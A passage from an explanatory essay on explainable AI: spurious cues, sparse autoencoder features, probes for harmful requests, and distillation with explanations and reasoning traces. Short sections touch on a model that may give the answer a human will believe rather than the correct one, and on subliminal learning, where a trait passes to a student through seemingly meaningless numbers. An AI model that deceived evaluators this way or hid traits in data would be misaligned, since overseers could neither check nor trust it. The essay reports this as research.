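| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the spurious model conclusively. The table shows that heat maps and concept scores lowered the spurious model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, and left the normal model at 4. This supports their conclusion but also suggests that "ineffective" is slightly too harsh, since that much doubt might be enough reason for a hospital to run more tests. Influential training images did not help people tell the two models apart.

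*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for cases where the user doesn't know the cue, and concludes that some post hoc explanations may be effective after all. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Software could detect a difference between the explanations of spurious and normal models that a person overlooks, as happened with the blue borders.

### Reading a model's internal features

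Researchers using newer methods look for cues in a network's activations, the internal numbers that Schut and colleagues searched for new chess ideas. People can rarely interpret a single activation, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a few "features" at a time out of a large set. They hope each feature will stand for something people can name, such as words about women.

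In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Sam Marks and colleagues used such features to remove an unwanted cue, gender, from a classifier. The classifier used the activations of a small language model to sort biographies into professors and nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could fit the data equally well using profession or gender. The researchers found 67 features behind the classifier's answers and examined the text that activated each one. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to a person's profession and switched them off. Then they tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

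| Classifier | Correct on profession | Correct on gender | Correct on profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| With 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Trained further on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time, so the researchers had removed nearly all of the cue. After further training, the edited classifier did about as well on average as one trained on balanced data. People's judgment about the features had replaced labelled examples from the new setting, as supporters of explanation would hope.

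However, the researchers chose the biographies themselves and knew that gender was the spurious cue, so the experiment doesn't show that people would discover one they didn't expect. The cue was also easy to remove. In an online discussion, Marks acknowledged a later finding that deleting gendered words does well on this task. He said this made him less confident that the method would work on harder cases, but he still thought it addressed a problem almost no other technique could solve.

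In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported less encouraging results. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They tested the probes on requests from other collections, including some disguised in ways that the training data lacked. They thought a probe limited to a few readable features might pick up fewer spurious cues than one that used all the activations.

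Instead, probes that used all the activations were nearly perfect, even on the new requests. Probes with about 20 features did well on requests like those in the training data but distinctly worse on the new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

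The features still helped the team find faults in the data. Using them, the team quickly saw that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a request ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the probes, which may have helped the ordinary probes too. But the features may not have been necessary even for finding such faults. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods were about as good at identifying spurious cues. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had found a strong simple method for comparison.

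Marks objected that the DeepMind comparison did not test whether understanding helps, because nobody read the features and decided which ones the probe should use. The experiment showed that readable parts do not necessarily make a classifier work better in a new setting, but a person who reads the parts and rejects the bad ones might still improve it. He regards the biography experiment as a fair test of that claim.

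This use of features depends on the autoencoder finding the right ones. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), features that showed whether a model could answer a question worked well on some new datasets and poorly on others, although ordinary probes also varied a lot. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. If real networks are similar, someone who checks every feature the autoencoder finds could easily miss the cue that matters.

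Other researchers use a network's internals to predict its behaviour without asking anyone to judge the features. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, identified the steps a language model uses to reach its answers on tasks such as recalling facts or following instructions. They then checked whether the model used those steps on new inputs. On unfamiliar kinds of input, this check predicted whether an answer would be correct more accurately than methods that did not use information about which parts of the network caused the answer.

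*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that a pattern inside a model can help predict its behavior on new data without causing that behavior. It compared many models on tasks such as deciding whether brackets match. Models with a certain internal pattern tended to follow the nested structure of the brackets in new examples, even when experiments on the pattern suggested that it hindered this. An explanation that is not faithful to how the model works can therefore still lead to a correct forecast, but someone who wanted to fix the model would need to know what causes its behavior.

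Both papers report successes on tasks that researchers chose in advance. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also favours using interpretation to predict how models behave on unfamiliar data, but says that detecting failures on such data remains a significant challenge.

### When a test in the new setting would do

If developers have labelled examples from the new setting, they should test the model on them. The result reflects the combined effect of every cue the model uses, including any that nobody has thought of. An explanation identifies a cue but doesn't show how many errors it will cause. If 80% of wolves and 20% of dogs in the new place stand on snow, the program that looks for snow will still classify 80% of the animals correctly. To predict that score from an explanation, the developers would also need to know how often wolves and dogs there stand on snow.

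Even then, an explanation can help them repair a model that fails. A list of the words the model relies on shows that message headers are the problem, which a score of 57.3% on web pages doesn't. An explanation can also suggest an easy test, such as pasting the mark onto a car.

Explanations could matter more where nobody can collect suitable examples, but people disagree about how often that happens. In the same online discussion, one reader doubted that it would be common, since anyone willing to put a lot of work into reading a model's internals could put that work into creating data instead. Marks gave the example of a language model that might be giving either the answer it calculates to be correct or the answer it calculates that the human will think is correct. These answers match whenever the human is right, so developers need questions that people get wrong to tell which one the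 model is giving. On the hardest questions, developers may not know when people are wrong.

The pneumonia model is a real example, since nobody could ethically send asthmatics home to test it. But the model was readable, and the suspicious fact was a single line that any doctor would question. The experiments with post hoc explanations and internal features mostly used headers, snow, tags and gendered words as the cues. Developers could also have found these cues by collecting a few examples that lacked them. Nobody has yet shown that these explanation methods work on a cue that is both unsuspected and impossible to test for.

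## Do explanations help one model learn from another?

Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from a large collection of text or images and train it further on their own task. This is called finetuning, and it is the most common form of transfer learning, which means using what a model learned on one task to help with another. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs. Developers usually use it because the student is smaller and cheaper to run. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, note that running a single language model with 175 billion parameters takes at least 350 gigabytes of memory on specialised hardware, which few product teams can afford.

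A model can be slow to learn from another model's answers alone. If a bank's model refuses an applicant with a low income, a new account and a late payment, a student model can't tell which of these mattered until it has seen many other applications. With an explanation, it might learn this at once. Researchers therefore expected student models to learn faster, or to handle unfamiliar cases better, if they received reasons as well as answers.

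### Measuring what the explanations add

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call an explanation useful if it helps a student predict what the teacher will do. Two identical students train on the same examples and the same answers from the teacher, and one of them also gets explanations. Both then predict the teacher's answers to new examples, with no explanations to help them. The value of the explanations is

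value = A(trained with explanations) − A(trained without explanations),

where A is the share of new examples on which the student agrees with the teacher.

Suppose two students learn from the bank model's decisions on 500 past applications, and one of them also gets explanations. On 1,000 new applications, the student with explanations agrees with the bank's model 890 times, and the other student agrees 840 times. The explanations therefore raise agreement by 0.89 − 0.84 = 0.05, or five percentage points. This measures how well a student copies the bank's model, so copying a wrong refusal also raises the student's score.

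The student model must not see explanations during the test because they can give away the teacher's answers. For example, an explanation program might highlight a loan applicant's income whenever the teacher approves and her account age whenever it refuses. A student that saw the highlights could then match every decision without having learned anything about lending.

Training a third student on random explanations is also worthwhile. If that student agreed 870 times, three of the five points would come from having something extra to learn, and only two from the content of the real explanations.

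Pruthi and colleagues tried seven kinds of feature attribution on a teacher that judged whether film reviews were positive. Some students learned to give weight to the words the explanation highlighted, and others learned to predict them. One student, trained on 2,000 reviews with only the teacher's answers, agreed with the teacher on 92.6% of new reviews. Agreement rose to 95.2% when the student also had highlights taken from the teacher's attention weights, the internal numbers that set how much each word affects the rest. With random highlights it was 92.4%. Highlights from LIME, the method that had exposed the misleading message headers in the religion experiment, left agreement unchanged at 92.6%.

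Random highlights seem more useful with a simpler kind of network. Trained on 4,000 reviews, it agreed with the teacher 71.1% of the time without explanations, 78.1% with highlights from attention weights and 75.8% with random highlights. The gain from random highlights was not statistically significant, but it suggests that part of the seven-point gain from attention highlights had little to do with which words they marked.

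Highlights by human experts also helped in an experiment where people supplied the answers too. With highlights, a student with 600 reviews improved from 75.5% to 81.5%, about the same as a student with 1,200 reviews and no explanations. The more highlighted words the researchers unmarked at random, the worse students did. The benefit shrank as the number of examples grew, and in a question-answering task it had disappeared by 16,000 examples. In these experiments, explanations mostly had the same effect as providing more answers would have. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) uses the student's success to train the explanations themselves.

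### Reasons that single out a feature

More answers don't help a model learn when a spurious cue fits all of them. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, set up such a case with agents, programs that learn by acting in a simulated world and receiving rewards. The agent had to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. During training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn its reward by attending to any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture.

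Agents without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Other agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature, such as shape. In the test, these agents chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although the rewards had not favoured it.

People hope for this benefit when a model moves to a new setting. But someone had to know the right feature already, because the researchers' software wrote the explanations. A teacher model that had learned to rely on colour would presumably have taught the other model to do the same.

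In related tasks, explanations drawn at random from other situations did not help agents learn. Showing agents the explanations without requiring them to predict the explanations did not help either. Lampinen and colleagues think an agent can ignore an explanation it only receives, much as people in the meal experiments could ignore an explanation that came with a recommendation.

Hsieh and colleagues had a language model write the reasons. Their teacher was Google's PaLM, and their smallest students were more than 2,000 times smaller. Asked how much carpet would cover a room 11 feet by 15, PaLM might write that area is length times width, a rule that a small model could otherwise need many examples to learn. The students practised two tasks, giving the answer and giving the reason, by minimising

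total error = error in answers + λ × error in reasons,

where λ sets how much the reasons count. In the test they gave only answers.

Student models trained on both answers and reasons beat those trained on answers alone in all four tests. The largest gain was from 43.6% to 49.6%, in a hard test of whether one statement follows from another. The other gains were between one and three points. In one test, students trained with reasons needed only an eighth of the examples to beat students trained on the answers to all of them.

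Reasons from a weaker language model also helped, but by less, which fits the idea that better reasons teach more. Students that had to write the reason and the answer as one continuous text did slightly worse on two of the tests than students that had never seen a reason.

### Reasoning traces as training data

Developers have since returned to training the student on a single text, now a reasoning trace followed by the answer, with far longer reasons than before. The student then keeps writing traces on new questions. Training on traces can therefore help in a way that Pruthi's and Hsieh's explanations could not, by teaching the student to work at length before it answers.

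The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025 along with several smaller models distilled from it. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) cites the documentation of one of these models, which gives a figure of 800,000 curated training examples. DeepSeek trained R1 partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the distilled models did better than a small model trained with the same reinforcement learning.

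Far fewer examples can be enough. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) finetuned an existing model on 17,000 examples from R1. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 16.7% to 56.7%.

Neither result shows what the traces contributed, because the students received traces and answers together. *Compress-Distill* (2026) trained students on a teacher's full traces, on shortened traces, or on answers alone, and the students with only answers did worst. Shortening the traces cut the training text to between 12% and 30% of its original length and made the students' own reasoning no more than a third as long, but the paper presents shortening as a trade-off.

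Some companies hide their models' reasoning traces, so researchers have tried inventing reasoning to go with the visible answers. *TraceForge* (2026) describes earlier work in which models learned better from invented traces than from answers alone, and sometimes better than from the original traces, although the invented traces worked less well for programming. A model can therefore learn from a trace that doesn't reflect how the teacher reached its answer.

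### Wrong reasons that teach nearly as well

Reasons may be good even when they are unfaithful. Li and colleagues tested whether reasons must be good for a model to learn from them. They damaged 4,618 correct traces in various ways and trained the same model on each version. The table gives the model's average score on four mathematics tests for each version.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
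| None | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reached wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Correct traces with half the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| Correct traces with 70% of the digits replaced | 62.0% |
| Correct traces with every digit replaced | 2.7% |
| Correct traces with all the steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Final solutions only, with the traces deleted | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a reasoning trace matters but the content of its steps hardly does. Even from a trace full of arithmetic errors, a student model can apparently learn to try an approach, check it and backtrack, as long as the steps come in a sensible order.

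The content of the traces matters more than "hardly" suggests. Correct traces raised the score by 9.6 points, and traces with wrong answers raised it by 6.4, a third less. The size of that difference is uncertain because most of it comes from one test, which has only about 30 questions, judging by its scores, which move in steps of 3.3 points. Three more right answers on that test would have nearly closed the gap. Content clearly mattered when every digit was random, because the model then lost almost all the ability it had started with.

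Later, larger studies support the finding about wrong answers. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) collected 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect traces for 3,000 mathematics problems. Students trained only on incorrect traces kept most of the improvement, and the difference was also small in science, programming and general reasoning. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), students could learn more from model-written traces that ended in wrong answers than from correct solutions written by people. The paper's explanation is that students learn more easily from text close to what they would write themselves.

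But a trace that ends in a wrong answer may still contain many correct steps, so these students may have learned from sound reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ruled this out by giving students reasoning about the wrong problem. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example had a maze, a correct path and a trace, which recorded the squares that a standard search method had considered and their estimated distances. For some students, the researchers paired each maze and its correct path with a trace from a different maze.

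| Students trained on | Mazes like those in training | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% solved | 0.1% solved |
| Paths with the right traces | 79.9% solved | 0.0% solved |
| Paths with traces from other mazes | 83.3% solved | 11.7% solved |

Students trained on irrelevant traces also produced irrelevant traces. None was a valid search of the maze being solved, yet these students solved slightly more mazes than students trained on the right traces. With a different kind of training maze, the advantage was much larger: they solved 89.1% of mazes, against 56.2%. Finetuning an existing language model on the same task gave broadly similar results.

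Swapping only a few of the traces made students worse, and accuracy recovered as the researchers swapped more. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that it matters more for the traces to be consistent than correct. The extra text may also let a model do more computation before it commits to a path, whatever the text appears to mean. That would explain why irrelevant traces helped here but irrelevant explanations didn't help Lampinen's agents, which did not have to write anything before they acted.

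### Where the content does count

Maze experiments are weak evidence about whether language models learn from the content of their training traces, because mazes have exact answers and a tiny vocabulary. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems with valid traces. When the training traces contained unnecessary steps, the models' own traces changed accordingly, so the models had learned more than a general format. On problems harder than those in training, the validity of a trace was increasingly unreliable as a sign that the answer was right. The paper warns against inferring from this that reasoning text does not matter, because a model that writes an invalid trace may still have done useful work internally.

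*Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites a controlled study in which a model wrote reasons to fit an answer it already knew, and training on those reasons could make students worse even though the answers were correct. This is hard to reconcile with the success of invented traces. The difference may lie in how well the text suits the student. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) describes several recent papers in which some correct traces taught better than others. Some of these papers recommend balancing how informative a trace is against how closely it resembles the student's own writing. Suitability to the student is a plausible explanation, but it will fit any result unless researchers can measure it before training.

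Content also matters when people or other models will use the student's reasons. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that distilled models' answers to medical questions improved while their written reasoning got worse. A diagnosis can be right for many wrong reasons, so a developer who checks only the diagnosis learns little about the trace. Developers often train one model on another's traces after keeping only those with right answers. The paper found more errors in the distilled models' reasoning even when the answer was right, so this filter would pass those errors on to the next student.

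### Traits that pass through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference from text unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and finetune a student on the rest. The student sometimes names cats when asked for its favourite animal.

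Nobody could tell from reading the numbers that they had anything to do with cats. One proposed explanation is that a model's preferences are entangled, so that making it slightly more likely to choose certain digits also makes it more likely to favour certain animals.

Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download and found the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, a form of finetuning that leaves a model's original settings unchanged and trains a much smaller set of adjustments to add to them. The effect faded with too few or too many adjustments and disappeared when they finetuned the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model named wolves in 50% of its replies when given the same opening instruction as in training, compared with 9% before training. With a different instruction, or none, the figure was 20% or lower.

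Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait. Their title overstates their evidence, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not publish the details of how it finetunes them. Nief and colleagues also found the effect for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had. Even if the effect is fragile, it shows that a student model can learn something from a text that no reader would find there.

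### Text for models and text for people

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) tested whether the text that trains models best is also the easiest for people to follow. It finetuned models on R1's reasoning traces, summaries of those traces, explanations of them written afterwards, or traces that a program had constructed to be correct. R1's traces produced the best performance overall, and a companion paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), reports that they did so for three of the four models. But the 100 people who rated the texts found R1's traces the least interpretable, giving them 3.39 out of 5 for interpretability and 4.59 out of 5 for the mental effort they required.

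Ratings don't measure what people would have learned, and the summaries and explanations may have lost something useful because a smaller model wrote them. But the last row of Li's table supports the same conclusion without relying on ratings. Li and colleagues deleted the traces but kept the final solutions, which were correct and explained step by step, and which a mathematics student would want to read. The model trained on these solutions scored 49.5%, lower than before this training.

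Pruthi and colleagues also tried their measure on people. They showed 30 participants 40 film reviews with the model's answers and highlighted words, then asked them to predict its answers to 20 more without highlights. Participants were right 69% of the time after seeing highlights from attention weights, which had taught the student models most; 68% after seeing LIME's; and 75% after seeing random words highlighted. With ten people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. Forty examples, far fewer than the models had, may also be too few for people to learn from. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people could alter the examples and watch how the model's prediction and explanation changed. They still predicted its answers only slightly better than by guessing, and explanations made no difference even when the model was a simple weighted sum of words.

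Models can also differ from one another in how much an explanation helps them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared explanations that help a model immediately predict another's answer with explanations that help train a student model to do so. For feature attributions put into words, success at one was a poor predictor of success at the other. A good result with a model student is therefore weak evidence that people will learn from the same explanations. Schut and colleagues still had to test their chess ideas on grandmasters, even though an early version of AlphaZero had learned them.
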